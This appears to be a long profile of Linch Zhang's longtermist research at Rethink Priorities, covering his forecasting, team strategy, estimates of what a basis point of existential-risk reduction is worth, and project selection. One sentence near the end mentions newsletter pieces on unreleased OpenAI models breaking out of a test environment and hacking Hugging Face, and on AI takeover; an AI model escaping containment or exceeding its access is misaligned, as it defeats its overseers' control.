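# Linch Zhang's longtermist research and writing at Rethink Priorities

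## Zhang's career and the team at Rethink Priorities

Linch (Linchuan) Zhang is a researcher and writer in the effective altruism (EA) movement who worked for several years at the think tank Rethink Priorities. People in the movement try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them also hold a view called longtermism, which says that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. That view leads them to worry about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Zhang has published most of his writing on the Effective Altruism Forum. He largely takes these premises as given and asks practical questions, such as how much money a given cut in existential risk is worth, which projects people should start, who should run them, and which grant applications should be approved.

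Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities and jointly ran it from 2018, as it grew from a two-person research team to more than 60 staff. It does commissioned research for funders and charities, pursues its own research agendas, and helps to start new projects. In its annual review, Rethink Priorities (2022) expected to spend about $7.5 million over the year. Animal welfare and longtermism each took 36% of research time, global health and development took 17%, and surveys and research on EA itself took 10%. The longtermist share was new, and that department grew from three people at the start of 2022 to 19 by November, counting temporary staff.

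### From forecasting to research

Zhang studied economics and mathematics, interned in data science at the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods in its early days, and worked as a software engineer at Google. In March 2020 he began forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic as an amateur on Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored on their accuracy. By the end of June he ranked 11th out of more than 1,000 people on the site's COVID-19 questions.

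Zhang (2020), in *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA*, an open question-and-answer thread, warned readers not to make too much of that rank. The ranking rewarded activity as well as accuracy, so an excellent forecaster who answered only a few questions would not appear near the top. Forecasts about the pandemic also tend to be right or wrong together, so one lucky guess can improve a forecaster's score on several questions. Across all subjects on Metaculus, Zhang ranked outside the top 50. He wrote that, at worst, his record justified only moderate confidence that he was somewhat above average at medium-term predictions about a new pandemic. His best guess was that it reflected more skill than that and that some of the skill would carry over to other subjects. When Wildeford asked what set him apart, Zhang first named answering more questions than most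 people and updating his answers faster. He listed knowing more facts about the virus last and said it probably helped a little.

In the same thread Zhang complained that there were more good forecasters than organisations willing and able to use them. He joined Rethink Priorities that October, and some of his work there took up the problem. The organisation's page of his research, *Linchuan Zhang*, includes two articles on what forecasting could do for longtermism. One argues that better forecasts over weeks to about three years could help reduce existential risk even if nobody gets better at predicting the distant future. Not all of Zhang's early work at the organisation was longtermist. The third article on the page is a joint review of studies that estimate the cost of producing cultured meat at scale.

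A year after joining, Zhang was helping to recruit. His hiring post for Rethink Priorities (2021) advertised four kinds of role in longtermism and AI governance, with researchers' pay at $65,000 to $85,000, and it gave applicants a list of drawbacks along with the attractions. One drawback reads, in full, "no senior longtermist researchers". The organisation was relatively new to the field, Zhang told applicants, although it had already produced some useful results and had a direct line to people who make decisions. So a newcomer would find interesting questions and good colleagues, but nobody with long experience of this particular kind of research. (One of the roles on offer was for a senior research manager, so the organisation presumably saw the gap too.)

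Zhang also warned that Rethink Priorities offered less research freedom than academia or independent blogging, used methods poorly suited to revolutionary discoveries, and had little interest in academic publication. Colleagues disputed parts of this in the comments. One pointed out that staff valued peer review, even though they did not chase publication counts as academics do, and that academia has its own constraints, such as pressure to work on fashionable topics. Zhang partly retracted his complaint about freedom after applications had closed. He had reached a natural break in his other research and felt uneasy about going straight into AI governance, so he had been brainstorming and contacting people about odd ideas, with Wildeford's full support. He concluded that there was more freedom than he had thought for people who want it and can justify it.

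### The General Longtermism team

In January 2022 Zhang began leading a new General Longtermism team at Rethink Priorities. The team had a much broader remit than the rest of the organization and could forgo research entirely if another activity looked better. A separate team worked on AI governance and strategy.

The new team's theory of change, its account of how its work would improve the world, put megaprojects first. These were projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. People in EA generally set the threshold at $100 million. The team's second aim was to clarify which "intermediate goals" people should pursue. An intermediate goal is a state of affairs that the world might reach in five to twenty years and that would leave it safer, such as having a reliable worldwide system for spotting new pathogens. Longtermists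 need such goals because nobody can act on the far future directly.

The team planned to work backwards, imagining such a project or goal already in place, comparing it with others, and asking what somebody could do today to bring it about. The answer might be a grant or more research, but the team's preferred option was to help found an organisation that could start small and later grow into the megaproject. The team would also look for people suited to longtermist work and help them test whether it was right for them.

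Reviewing the year for Rethink Priorities, Zhang wrote that in practice the team had focused mainly on more modest, "somewhat scalable" entrepreneurial projects, and secondarily on whatever projects and research questions looked especially valuable as they came up. Small projects that seemed cost-effective had been significantly easier to find than large ones, and team members also preferred smaller projects. All this happened before the funding crisis at the end of the year and independently of it.

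From January to November 2022 the team did about 54.5 staff-months of research, an average of about five full-time people, and spent about $721,000. That is about $13,200 per staff-month, or nearly $160,000 a year for each full-time position. Pay accounted for most of the spending, and operations overhead made up about a quarter of it ($179,000).

Much of the capacity behind that average arrived late. Renan Araujo, Ben Snodin and Max Räuker joined in February, but Räuker left in May to work on AI governance. Marie Buhl joined in August, and the research fellows Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien joined in September. The team therefore reached its full size of seven about two months before events forced it to reconsider its purpose.

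Zhang deliberately wrote about "outputs and outcomes" instead of impact because he thought nearly all of the impact, if there was any, would come after 2022 and would need a lot more work from the team or from others. This seems right for a team that was trying to start things, but it means the figures above show what the work cost and very little about whether the money was well spent.

### The collapse of FTX

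Technology shares fell heavily during 2022, and EA depended on donors whose wealth was tied to them. In November, the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, ending the FTX Future Fund, a major source of longtermist grants. Zhang guessed that the total money available to EA had "roughly halved twice" since the start of the year, leaving about a quarter. He said he had not evaluated this rigorously.

Even a rough guess of that size was enough to undermine the original plan. If a movement loses three quarters of its money, a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year takes four times as large a share of what remains, and it has to beat everything else the same money could buy. Zhang thought megaprojects should become a lower priority, with possible exceptions for a few of the most robust or highest-impact ones. Expensive pilots and research into megaprojects also became less valuable, since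 there is little point in testing or carefully planning something nobody will fund.

The team had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023. Rethink Priorities as a whole also had reserves, but expected to delay some of its most promising new projects until it found other donors.

The crash mostly ended a stated strategy that the team was no longer following very closely. The team had already drifted towards smaller projects, and it had been getting criticism of the "megaproject" label for unrelated reasons. The crash also raised the wider question of whether the team should be trying to start projects at all. Zhang thought it might have opened up new research questions, for instance about structural weaknesses in the EA movement that somebody ought to find and fix. But the two options he considered most plausible for 2023 were to keep researching new entrepreneurial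 projects, or to merge the team into the neighbouring AI governance team and do strategy research aimed at making an AI catastrophe less likely.

### A new strategy and a new leader

The team spent about three months looking at alternatives, and supporting new projects remained every member's first choice. Rethink Priorities (2023) published the resulting strategy in May, with Snodin as its main author. It covered April to October 2023 and applied to four people: Snodin, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araujo. They had a new name, the Existential Security team, and a plan for dividing up their time:

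- 65% for longtermist entrepreneurship, which meant developing project ideas, finding founders and supporting them;
- 25% for research on high-level strategic questions, beginning with what kind of EA movement people should want to build;
- 10% for urgent opportunities and for projects that individual members were keen on.

The team aimed to have five detailed project proposals by the end of June, and one new project running and one piece of strategic research by the end of October.

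The plan lasted about a month in this form. On 12 June Snodin announced that the team was dropping the strategic research, suspending the flexible time, and would help launch only AI-related projects for the rest of 2023. Snodin explained that the programme was very ambitious for such a small team, and that most of the best ideas so far had concerned AI, where some projects suddenly looked more tractable. Although the change came quickly, the team had been working to the plan since March and so had two or three months of experience to go on. The new plan combined the two options that Zhang had described the previous winter, keeping the first option's method of starting projects and adopting the second's focus on AI.

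Zhang was no longer in charge by then and was pursuing a separate research agenda on longtermist strategy. When a reader of Snodin's (2023) strategy post asked why, Zhang replied that he had "never really wanted to be a manager". He had taken the job because he thought that EA was short of management capacity and that this team could pursue important projects. He still believed both, but he did not consider himself an unusually good fit for the role. He did think he had built a strong and capable team in 2022, with a lot of help from others.

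The team's second strategy did not last much longer than its first. Snodin looked back on it at the end of 2023, after the organisation had put about two and a half staff-years into launching AI projects. The team was itself running one AI advocacy project and was about to launch another project, with outside founders, to prepare students for careers in US policy. That roughly met the target of one launch, a couple of months late. The team had fallen behind on its other goals or given them less priority.

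Nevertheless, the team was moving away from incubation. Funding was harder to find than Snodin had expected even after FTX's collapse, and funders were sceptical of incubation in particular. Some doubted that a shortage of projects was the main problem, and others doubted that handing ideas to founders works as well as letting them develop their own. AI projects were also a poor fit for a team of generalists, because their founders needed specialist knowledge and contacts. Snodin also thought there were fewer strong founders than hoped, but had low confidence in this judgement, which rested on one full search. The team would now consider running important projects in-house while it decided what to do next. Snodin was stepping back too, but wrote that this was not the reason for the change. Within two years of its founding, the team had parted with its first two leaders and abandoned two strategies.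 Wildeford, to whom the team had reported, later gave up the joint leadership of Rethink Priorities to concentrate on AI.

### The Linchpin and Forethought

Zhang continued to make grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, and on 2 July 2025 he launched a newsletter called The Linchpin. In *Surprising but Inevitable*, Linch (2026) counted 21 posts, 1,000 subscribers and about 100,000 readers in the first six months. The newsletter's subjects are much more varied than those of his Rethink Priorities years, and include why people have come to value their lives so highly, why states go to war when they could bargain, the stories of Ted Chiang, and rock-paper-scissors tournaments between computer programs.

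Some of Zhang's newer writing bears on his older work. In December 2025, he argued that altruists should be risk-seeking with their donations. He reasoned that one person's gift is tiny compared with the problem it addresses, and that over such a small range the curve relating money to good done is nearly straight. Twice the money therefore does about twice the good, and a donor has no reason to prefer a safe option to a gamble with a better average result. This supports being risk-neutral more than risk-seeking, but either way it is a reason against the caution that many donors feel.

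At the start of 2026 Zhang called AI "likely the biggest deal this century" and said he wanted to address it more directly. He had already drafted parts of a post making the simplest possible case for AI danger, and in February he published a post setting out his basic case for expecting an AI catastrophe. In April he predicted in *The Linchpin* that AI would overtake nearly all human fiction writers, perhaps in a year and perhaps in several (Linch, 2026). Later issues listed in Reletter's *The Linchpin* include an explanation of "neuralese" (reasoning an AI model does in a form people cannot read), a short story about an invented AI company, and an account of how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The most recent is a recorded conversation with the writer Daniel Muñoz about how an AI takeover might happen.

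Zhang is now a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that works on how to navigate the transition to advanced AI, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*, a profile of one of its research fellows. He probably started in 2026, since that January he was still writing as if he did not know what job he would have that year. Forethought's *Linch Zhang*, a short biography, also describes him as a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, but that may be out of date, since his newsletter profile lists grantmaking among his past jobs. The biography lists no articles, and for now the newsletter is the main public record of his current work.

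## Estimating what risk reduction and research are worth

In November 2021, about two months before he began leading the General Longtermism team, Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much EA should pay for a 0.01% cut in existential risk. He meant an absolute cut of 0.01 percentage points (one basis point), such as from 3% to 2.99%. He asked them to consider risks over the next hundred years and imagine a funder like Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that shared EA's aims and had plenty of ready cash.

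Zhang used a non-standard definition of existential risk, which covered any catastrophe that would permanently keep the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below 50% of what it could otherwise have reached. Extinction counts as 0%, and the worst possible future of mass suffering counts as −100%. A permanent world dictatorship could also qualify, even if nobody died while it took power.

### The price of a basis point

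Zhang offered an answer of his own in tiers and called it "very fragile":

- At about $100 million per basis point, EA should fund the work, provided the estimate is resilient, meaning that further research is unlikely to move it much.
- At about $300 million, he leaned towards funding if the opportunity was time-sensitive. Otherwise he wanted more research first.
- At about $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding the work now but thought research and seed money were justified, partly because EA might have more to spend later.
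- Far above $10 billion, he was against funding and leaned against deep research as well.

He allowed exceptions to the last tier for plans of extreme scale or clarity. For example, a guaranteed $100 trillion plan to solve AI risk would deserve a research project, even though EA could not pay for the plan itself.

A price like this limits how much research on any topic can be worth. Zhang illustrated this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk this century, which were one in a million for asteroids and one in a thousand for climate change. The table applies the $100 million price to those two estimates and to Ord's much larger ones for pandemics and AI.

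| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Basis points | Value of removing all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | $1 million |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 billion |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | 300 | $30 billion |
| AI | 10% | 1,000 | $100 billion |

If every realistic way of dealing with asteroids costs far more than $1 million, a longtermist organisation should work on something else unless it has other reasons to care about them. Research alone could cost $1 million. A full-time position on Zhang's team cost nearly $160,000 a year, so employing one person to study asteroids would cost that much in a little over six years.

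A small risk may be cheap to reduce, so the ceiling alone does not determine the ranking. Zhang described a hypothetical $100,000 project that removes a tenth of the asteroid risk, has negligible downsides and needs little oversight. That reduction is a thousandth of a basis point, so the project would exactly match the rate of $100 million per basis point, and he considered it a pretty good deal. He doubted that such projects are common, since few estimates that small are resilient and finding and assessing a project takes a lot of time relative to its size.

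Zhang got to $100 million by working back from a particular intervention, which he declined to name when asked. Over the previous few years, people had changed their minds and decided it was worth funding, without learning anything very important about it, so he inferred the price they had come to accept. He then raised that price because he might be too fond of the intervention, in which case it reduced less risk per dollar than he thought, and because he expected more money to reach longtermist causes than the first figure implied.

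He also had two informal checks. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants to reduce existential risk, gave similar numbers. A friend divided all of EA's money by all the remaining risk, adjusted for the difference between average and marginal projects, and got a slightly lower figure. Commenters put EA's funds at about $50 billion, and Ord put total existential risk at one in six, or 1,667 basis points. Dividing the two gives about $30 million per basis point before the adjustment.

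### The rival answers

Oliver Habryka, who also made grants for the LTFF, gave a gut estimate of $1 billion and said the figure was probably higher on the margin. He thought EA had plenty of money and that its current projects were clearly better value than this, but saw little hope of expanding them drastically without losing that advantage.

A commenter called Khorton estimated the value of reducing extinction risk by counting only people already alive. For seven billion people, a basis point of extinction risk is 700,000 expected deaths. The best global health charities could save a life for about $5,000, so avoiding those deaths should be worth $3.5 billion even to someone not especially concerned about future people. Replies pointed out that some longtermist work, such as helping civilisation recover from a collapse, would save far fewer people than everyone alive, and that longtermists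 did not have that much money. At $3.5 billion per basis point, $50 billion would pay for a reduction of about 14 basis points.

William Kiely began with nearly the same calculation, multiplying 800,000 lives by $4,250 to get $3.4 billion. He then used a guess by Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that LTFF grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants to global health. Dividing by those multiples gives $340 million and $34 million. Kiely said this was the wrong method because it assumes the effectiveness it is meant to estimate. Zhang's figure falls within his range, but that agreement is little stronger as evidence than Todd's guess.

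Simon Skade asked how much likelier a catastrophe would become if EA lost various amounts of money. He guessed 10% if it lost nothing, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion and 17% if it lost all $50 billion. By these guesses, losing the first $2 billion adds 13 basis points of risk, or one for every $154 million. The guesses are subjective, but they at least concern the marginal dollar, which is the one a funder has to decide about.

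Zach Stein-Perlman first put the value of one basis point of risk reduction at $50 million of well-directed spending. But he would not take $100 million away from longtermist organisations to buy one basis point, because he thought the money would do more good where it was (the LTFF had spent less than $6 million in its history). He settled on about $25 million of well-directed money, or $50 million of longtermist funding as people actually spend it.

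The highest of the commonly cited figures, $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, came from an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Zhang brought it up himself and was confused by how far it was from his own number. Another commenter explained that Cotra had been describing research to speed up the response to new pathogens, a deliberately conservative case that could absorb a lot of money, and that she thought work on AI was more cost-effective. The figure was therefore a lower bound on the cost-effectiveness of longtermist spending, and Open Philanthropy hoped to do much better. The case for spending even at that rate depends on caring about future people, because $200 trillion spread over eight billion present lives is $25,000 a life, about five times what the best health charities need to save one.

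### Value, funding bar and cost

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Willingness to pay, in the sense Khorton used, measures how much a benefit is worth. A funding bar is the highest price a funder should accept, given its budget and what else it could buy. The cost of reducing risk is what a project has to spend to do it, which can be learned only from evidence about projects.

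Estimates of what reducing existential risk is worth are far higher than any plausible funding bar. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even without counting future generations. By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $1,000 to each American, or more than $300 billion to the country. This is a reason for governments to spend more, but a foundation with a few billion dollars cannot use it to choose between two grants.

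In 2021, the forecaster Nuño Sempere had given Zhang an answer of this kind, more than $70 billion, by adding up the discounted value of future lives. He later came to think that such figures had led people to overvalue longtermist projects. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) illustrates the mistake with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health, and he would pay that if he had to, but excellent ones cost less than $500. He argues that funders should likewise look for the cheapest way to reduce risk by a basis point, however much that reduction is worth.

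Nobody in these discussions had measured the cost, and Zhang came close to saying so when he proposed a fund built around his figures. His *.01% Fund* (2022) would have given seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million to projects that, if everything went well, could each cut existential risk by more than a basis point for $100 million to $1 billion. Successful projects would move on to larger funders. Zhang hoped that a clear numerical target would make applicants more ambitious and help grantmakers learn to judge quantitative claims. When a commenter asked him to list some existing projects and how much he thought each reduced risk, he replied that he had no effectiveness model on hand for any of them. Most work so far had been indirect, such as building the movement or deciding priorities, and he thought people working on AI often could not tell whether they were raising or lowering the risk.

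Another commenter pointed out a problem with measuring risk reduction in absolute basis points. Suppose a project eliminates a 1% risk of catastrophe. If there are no other risks, the total risk falls from 1% to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. If independent risks already make catastrophe 99% likely, the total falls only from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of one basis point. The project raises the chance of survival by the same proportion in both cases, but it looks 100 times as cost-effective in the first. Zhang thought this might be important. He had chosen absolute basis points partly because they were simple and easy to compare with Open Philanthropy's numbers.

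By September 2022 he had no real plans to start the fund.

### How the figure travelled

Meanwhile, Lifland (2022) used the range outside the proposal. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, he asked whether existential risk would still be a priority for someone who cared only about people alive today. He divided $100 million to $1 billion by the 800,000 present lives in a basis point and got $125 to $1,250 per life saved. He listed this in a table with other estimates, including $4,500 for bednets and similar health programmes, and $125 was the best figure in the table.

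Joshua TM, who co-led biosecurity grantmaking at the organisation Effective Giving, objected that Zhang had proposed a threshold without estimating what risk reduction costs. Proposing that GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, recommend only programmes that save a life for $500 would not show that any such programmes exist. The threshold also seemed to count the value of future lives, so it could not be used to test what follows from ignoring them. And if it drew on projects that stop a catastrophe from causing extinction, eight billion was the wrong number of lives to divide by. Lifland accepted part of this in a footnote, writing that measures such as refuges had informed a substantial portion of Zhang's estimate and that the figure perhaps deserved a moderate penalty.

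Joshua TM was also worried about long citation trails that end in a very rough guess. On 21 September 2022 Zhang added a similar warning to both of his posts, saying that the numbers were off the cuff and not at all robust. He feared information cascades, in which people adopt a figure because others have, and the repetition starts to look like evidence. He still thought it reasonable to use the numbers roughly when time was short, partly because others had independently reached similar ones. He tentatively thought the true price was more likely to be higher than lower, but he saw a reason to keep the bar strict because he thought overspending on marginal projects did more harm than underspending.

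People kept using these figures. In an unpublished document, Thomas Kwa used Zhang's estimate to derive prices for a wide range of things in EA. The charity evaluator SoGive collected answers from Zhang and others, took the median of $1 billion, and proposed £750 million per basis point as a tentative standard for longtermist charities, while reprinting Zhang's warning. Vasco Grilo took a median of about $460 million from his own collection of funding bars and treated it as a measure of how much a dollar reduces risk. Multiplying this reduction by the number of people who might ever live implied that a dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives. Grilo rejected that conclusion because he doubted that preventing extinction soon makes an astronomically good future much more likely, but he did not question using funding bars this way.

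Sempere tried to build thresholds without leaning on earlier answers, in work that SoGive commissioned and that he published in July 2026, some years after writing it. He arrived at three:

- About $5.4 million per basis point is a price funders should accept eagerly. It comes from dividing the $3–15 billion he thought available by a total risk of 7–30%.
- About $27 million is his median estimate for technical AI safety research, which he suggested as a benchmark for other projects.
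- About $3 billion is a price nobody should exceed. It is roughly what a basis point would cost if 10 to 100 million people worked for 5 to 50 years to bring a certain catastrophe down to no risk.

Zhang's $100 million figure is nearly four times the AI benchmark, which suggests that it was too high. But the benchmark is too uncertain to prove this, since Sempere's inputs allow anything from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Sempere also assumed less than a third of the $50 billion in funding that people had in mind in 2021, which explains part of the gap because a funder with less money has to be more selective.

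### A researcher's year

In October 2021, a month before the basis-point question, Zhang was recruiting for Rethink Priorities. Somebody who worked with QURI, a small research group that worked on estimation, asked him how much more good they would do by joining. Zhang guessed that a year's work by a junior longtermist researcher was worth about as much as adding $2.2 million to EA's capital.

He reached this estimate by guessing how much research that advises funders improves their decisions. Different assumptions gave averages from the middle six figures to the high seven figures per researcher, with a median of $1–2 million that he called "very not robust". He thought the chance that the work did net harm was above 5%. The calculation left out that somebody else might do the job nearly as well, which lowers the value of joining, and that an early recruit helps a young organisation grow.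 He thought the second factor was slightly stronger, so his estimate was a little above the median.

Zhang checked both ends of the range. For the first check, he used his colleague Michael Aird, who also worked part-time for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement. Aird was about equally happy to spend an extra hour on either job, and valuing his research time at the rate implied by his grantmaking gave a figure near the top of the range. For the second, Zhang compared the value of Rethink Priorities' researchers with EA's total spending, which was about $400 million a year. Rethink Priorities had recently had about 12 researchers. At $8 million each, they would be responsible for roughly a quarter of the quality of all EA's spending decisions. Zhang found 1.5% much easier to defend, which comes to $6 million a year, or $500,000 per researcher.

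Aird disagreed with how Zhang had used dollars, arguing that adding a dollar to EA's funds is different from steering an existing dollar to a better use, and that the two might differ a lot in value. Zhang replied that he usually thought of good advice as improving a grant by less than 100%, perhaps 20–50%. On that view, a report that redirects $10 million is worth $2–5 million. Aird then withdrew his tentative claim about which kind of dollar was worth more, but kept the distinction. Zhang conceded that he might have counted some benefits twice, because a donor's money usually passes through another grantmaker before it reaches the people doing the work.

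If a basis point of risk reduction is worth $100 million and a person-year of research is worth $2.2 million, each person-year is worth about 1/45 of a basis point. A team of seven would then need six or seven years to produce research worth one basis point. That research would still be worth much more than it costs, since *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (Linch, 2024) estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years. But this comparison relies on a recruiter's guess about the benefit, which is harder to check than the cost.

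### The motivated reasoning critique

Zhang had recently explained why such guesses deserve suspicion. *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, September 2021) argues that people in EA look harder for reasons to believe what they would like to be true, and that the movement's structure makes this worse.

His main example was a consultant who had written a cost-effectiveness study for a medical device company. The company was honest and never pressured the consultant. Rereading the study ten years later, the consultant saw that nearly every choice had slightly favoured the device, so the "base case" was closer to a best case. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable by itself.

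Selection can produce the same result even if every individual is unbiased. People who think cryptocurrency will rise enormously are the ones who start cryptocurrency companies, so a newcomer who asks around the industry will hear mostly from optimists. People who think EA organisations do a great deal of good are the ones who work at them and write about them. Reading five studies instead of one helps only if their authors lean in different directions. Zhang thought EA was especially prone to these problems because it had strong ideological reasons to favour certain answers, rarely found out whether it had been right, and had little contact with respected outsiders who disagreed.

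If motivated reasoning is common, he wrote, critics should find that an organisation's errors mostly favour the conclusion it wanted, and careful reanalysis should usually lower the estimated impact. He gave several examples that fit. Cotra had followed up some of the career changes for which 80,000 Hours claimed credit, and some of the people involved described a significantly smaller role for the organisation. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had discounted future donations at 3.5% a year when other EA organisations were using rates of about 10–20%. An outside review of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, produced noticeably lower numbers than ALLFED's own analysis. (The reviewer added that ALLFED was unusual mainly for publishing its numbers at all.)

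The argument has some force against Zhang's own estimates. He was reassured that others had reached similar prices for a basis point of risk reduction, but they were mostly members of one movement who read the same forum and already thought existential risk was worth paying to reduce. When he estimated what a year of a researcher's work was worth, he was also valuing his own job. He noticed this at the time, remarking that he knew of no colleague who had researched a donation opportunity and concluded that it was clearly a better bet than Rethink Priorities, and that there were self-serving reasons for this.

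He still favoured using numbers. Verbal arguments suffer from the same biases and are harder to check, because nobody can find where the author skewed an estimate. A commenter replied that for many longtermist questions, a useful model takes about a year to build and still relies on the modeller's intuition for inputs. Zhang agreed that these questions are hard to model but was even more suspicious of the alternatives. He pointed out that medicine is harder to test than physics, but doctors' intuitions are still no substitute for trials.

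The same commenter observed that Zhang had selected his evidence by looking for cases that fitted. Zhang agreed completely. He said the theoretical part was stronger than the empirical part, and that the examples showed only that there was some motivated reasoning in EA and that it might be common. To learn more, he said, somebody would have to go through a representative sample of impact assessments. He also admitted to cutting a caveat from the post, which was that an organisation that honestly estimates the value of 20 projects and picks the best two will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. Later reviews will then lower its figures even if nobody wanted a particular answer.

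A year later Zhang judged that the post had "mostly wasted time". He thought he had wrongly treated EA as a single body, when a small core of people made most of the important decisions and he had criticised few or none of those decisions. He had also criticised things people did, when failing to act was arguably the bigger problem. Most importantly, he knew of no decision that had improved because of the post. A reader objected that 11 other posts had cited it and that people might have changed their minds without telling him. Zhang answered that EA is small enough that he would have heard of at least one large change, and that citations which don't improve anyone's thinking just waste more time.

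He preferred another of his posts, which had taken much less time. In it, he asked readers which numbers everyone in EA should know, like the lists that programmers and cell biologists use. Readers suggested the cost of saving a life, the number of chickens on farms, world GDP and dozens more, corrected one another's order-of-magnitude errors, and published the results as a deck of flashcards. Zhang thought this had probably made EA a little more quantitative. The volunteers who made the cards had trouble finding a reliable figure for the total capital available to EA, which several of the basis-point estimates required.

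## Choosing projects and finding founders

A price for a basis point is useful only if there are projects to apply it to. When Zhang's team looked for longtermist megaprojects in 2022, people had proposed far more ideas than it could evaluate carefully. The team needed a quick way to choose which ideas to examine more closely, and then people to run the projects.

### Sorting the ideas

Zhang described the procedure in his review of the year for Rethink Priorities, adding that the real process was messier than his account. The team collected a few hundred ideas from existing lists, conversations with experts and its own members. It then removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague to assess, clearly low in impact or unable to grow very large, which left slightly more than 100.

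Marie Buhl and Renan Araujo, with some help from teammates, quickly scored each remaining idea on five weighted factors: impact at scale, tractability, downside risk, cost, and whether the team had a comparative advantage in working on it. Zhang had led the first attempts at this scoring model, and Max Räuker and Araujo had continued them until Buhl joined.

Models of this kind usually add up the weighted scores. This is quick, but it lets a very high score on one factor make up for a very low score on another. An idea with enormous potential and almost no chance of working can rank in the middle, whereas multiplying the two factors would put it near the bottom. The fifth factor also makes the ranking specific to this team, so another organisation could not simply adopt it.

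The team then grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers' ranks differed, as Snodin later explained. It looked further into ideas that scored well, ideas the scorers disagreed on, and some that just seemed interesting.

An invented example shows why disagreement can justify research. Two people score two projects out of 10:

| Invented project | First scorer | Second scorer | Average |
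|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

If the team had to choose now, it would choose A, which both scorers rate at 6. Suppose it can study B first, and the two scorers are equally likely to be right about B. If the study shows that B is worth 9, the team switches to B. If it shows that B is worth 2, the team stays with A. The average result is 7.5, so the study is worth 1.5 points. Studying A would gain nothing, because the scorers already agree on its value.

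A short study will not completely settle which scorer is right. If it identifies the right one only three times in four, a favourable result makes B worth 7.25 on average, and the gain from the study falls to about 0.6 points. That may still be worth a few hours' work. The method can miss an error in scoring that colleagues with similar views share.

The next step was the research speedrun, a shallow investigation lasting about ten hours. Buhl, Räuker, Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Emma Williamson completed 13 of a planned 20 before FTX collapsed. Together these took about 130 hours, less than one of the team's 54.5 staff-months. Some dealt with internal questions, such as which cause areas the team should focus on, so fewer than 13 project ideas got this much attention.

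Buhl introduced a public series of speedruns in February 2023, according to the list of posts on the EA Forum's *Megaprojects* page. When choosing what to publish, the team favoured speedruns that might lead somebody to act or that contained new ideas, and counted against those that would take a lot of work to write up or could do harm. A reader pointed out that omitting the unpromising ideas would give outsiders a skewed sample, and suggested publishing at least the topics of all the speedruns. Zhang thought this made sense and expected the team to do so by default.

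The scoring model was nearly good enough to share when the fall in funding made it less useful. Zhang still expected to publish some version in early 2023. By May, most of the prioritisation work remained private, but the team had released a rough list of project titles with a few links.

Some ideas went on to deeper study. Kraprayoon examined the mass use of ultraviolet light and other technologies to sterilise indoor air and found the case reasonably convincing. He worked with the nonprofit 1Day Sooner on a report for funders and a submission to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and ran surveys of what Americans thought of the technology. Buhl looked at ways to support independent researchers, such as open-ended fellowships or an organisation that would give them an institutional home. Räuker studied how people enter AI safety work and came up with two recruitment schemes that seemed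 worth piloting. Nobody took them over when he left the team. (Zhang noted that the initial pitch for each of these ideas came from outside the team.)

### Three routes to an organisation

The team had three ways of turning an idea into an organisation, and the main one was to choose a project before looking for founders. It would pick ideas that looked good assuming an ideal founder was available, narrow them to between five and ten with feasibility studies, and then try to recruit founders.

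The founder-first route was to list talented people and then look for a project to suit each of them. The project might be less promising in the abstract, but the fit would be unusually good. Snodin thought fit might matter as much as the choice of project, since an excellent project can achieve nothing or do harm if it is run badly. If so, the main route was weaker for ranking projects as if each had an ideal founder, because that left out one of the biggest influences on whether a project would work.

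The third route was to find existing organisations and help them with operations. Zhang encouraged Rethink Priorities to set up a team for this. By his own account, he mainly said that it should exist, and colleagues designed and staffed it. The Special Projects team, led by acting director Carolyn Footitt, announced its programme in September 2022. It helped Rethink Priorities' own staff launch projects, and for a fee it gave outside projects fiscal sponsorship, which meant handling their operations and overseeing their finances while the founders stayed in charge. Zhang's team helped choose which projects to sponsor. In May 2023, Snodin's plans for supporting founders still included the Special Projects team.

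Two of the most concrete results of 2022 came from projects founded by members of Zhang's team. Araujo co-founded Condor Camp, which looks for exceptionally able Brazilian students and introduces them to longtermist causes. Its pilot took 13 students to a workshop in Cusco, Peru. Participants later started Brazil's first EA university group, at the University of São Paulo, and the country's first university group on AI safety. Zhang credited the camp with these results, though students selected for their talent might have started groups anyway.

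Snodin spent most of April to September on the other project, Pathfinder, which he founded with Claire Boine to help people with at least five years' work experience move into higher-impact jobs. It offered career advice, coaching, mentoring and introductions to employers, and had reached 110 people by December. Snodin had stepped back by then for personal reasons.

Both projects were looking for money at the end of 2022, when funding was hard to get. Condor Camp wanted to run a second workshop and hackathons on AI safety. The team was still in contact with it the following spring. Pathfinder hoped to serve another 166 people in 2023.

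### The early-warning forecasting centre

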